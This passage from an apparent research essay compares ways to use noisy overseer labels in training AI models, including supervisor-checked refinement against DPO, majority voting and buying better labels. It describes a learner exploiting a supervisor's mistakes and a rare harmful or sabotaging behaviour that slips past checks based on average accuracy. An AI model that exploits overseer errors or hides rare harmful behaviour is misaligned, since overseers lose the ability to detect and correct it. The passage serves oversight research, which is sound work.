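This method did better than DPO in all four settings. Because training starts over for each model, a model can change a lot without inheriting the previous one's errors. The comparisons were essential, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking the supervisor.

Ye and colleagues argue that the examples improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. Their argument assumes that new answers are at least as likely to be right as existing ones. Suppose 99% of the existing answers are right but only 98% of the new ones are, and their errors are independent. Replacing an existing answer with a new one is then about twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one, so the supervisor must choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time for the examples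 to improve. The more reliable the examples already are, the harder it is to improve them this way. A vote among several supervisors could help, if their mistakes differed.

Ye and colleagues also tested people under time pressure. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another chose the model's correct definition. Refinement improved the model over two rounds, while DPO levelled off. But people chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, which leaves less room for further improvement.

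DPO is only one way to learn from preferences, and unlike some others it doesn't train a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't refute Christiano's argument about rewards. It does show that a learner may exploit a supervisor's mistakes in practice even when it could in principle learn to ignore them.

### Several labels or more examples

Voting on training answers uses consultations that could have labeled more examples. With 30,000 consultations and an independent error rate of 1%, an overseer could label 30,000 examples once, with about 300 errors. It could instead label 10,000 examples three times each and take majority votes, leaving about three errors.

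For testing, labelling more examples is usually better than labelling the same ones repeatedly. Dorner and Hardt proved in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that the best way to find the better of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two groups) is to label each test item once, if the total number of labels is large enough. A rough version of the argument is that if each label is right with probability p, taking a majority vote of three labels per item multiplies the average measured difference between the classifiers by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. Using those labels to test three times as many items instead makes the difference √3, or about 1.73, times as large relative to chance variation.

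Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions. Repeated labels may be better if new test items are expensive, if labelling errors favour the worse classifier, or if the purpose is to measure a classifier's exact accuracy. The last exception matters for overseers because a designer can't reliably tell whether a model fails once in 10,000 questions if 1% of the labels are wrong.

In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) found that training on repeated labels sometimes produced better models and sometimes did not, depending on how noisy the labels were. They calculated that a vote of three raises label accuracy from 70% to about 78%, but that when each label is already 90% accurate, going from three votes to eleven adds little. Relabelling only the most uncertain examples generally worked better than relabelling all of them.

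Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that labelling each example several times matters more as the labels get noisier. When they trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits from labels with controlled amounts of error, a network given only one label per image learned nothing at very high noise levels. They also trained a network to predict which of two poker hands was stronger, using labels from randomly dealt cards. Labelling each hand fewer times made learning faster at first but generally lowered the best accuracy the network reached. By contrast, Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that single labels on more examples worked better for language models with realistic labelling errors.

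Another option is to buy better labels from a different source, which is the only useful option if every copy makes the same mistakes. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models on a mixture of labels from a small model and correct labels that cost ten times as much. With a budget worth up to 64 correct labels, buying only the small model's labels worked best. A mixture was best with a budget worth 256 to 512 correct labels, and buying only correct labels was best above about 1,000.

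These experiments measured average accuracy, which hardly changes if a model learns one harmful behaviour that it shows once in 100,000 answers. If an overseer has a 1% error rate, voting on its labels might therefore add little average accuracy but still be needed to keep sabotage out of the training data. Voting takes fewer consultations per example if a third copy is asked only when the first two disagree. The same 30,000 consultations would then cover about 14,850 yes-or-no examples, with four or five wrong labels.
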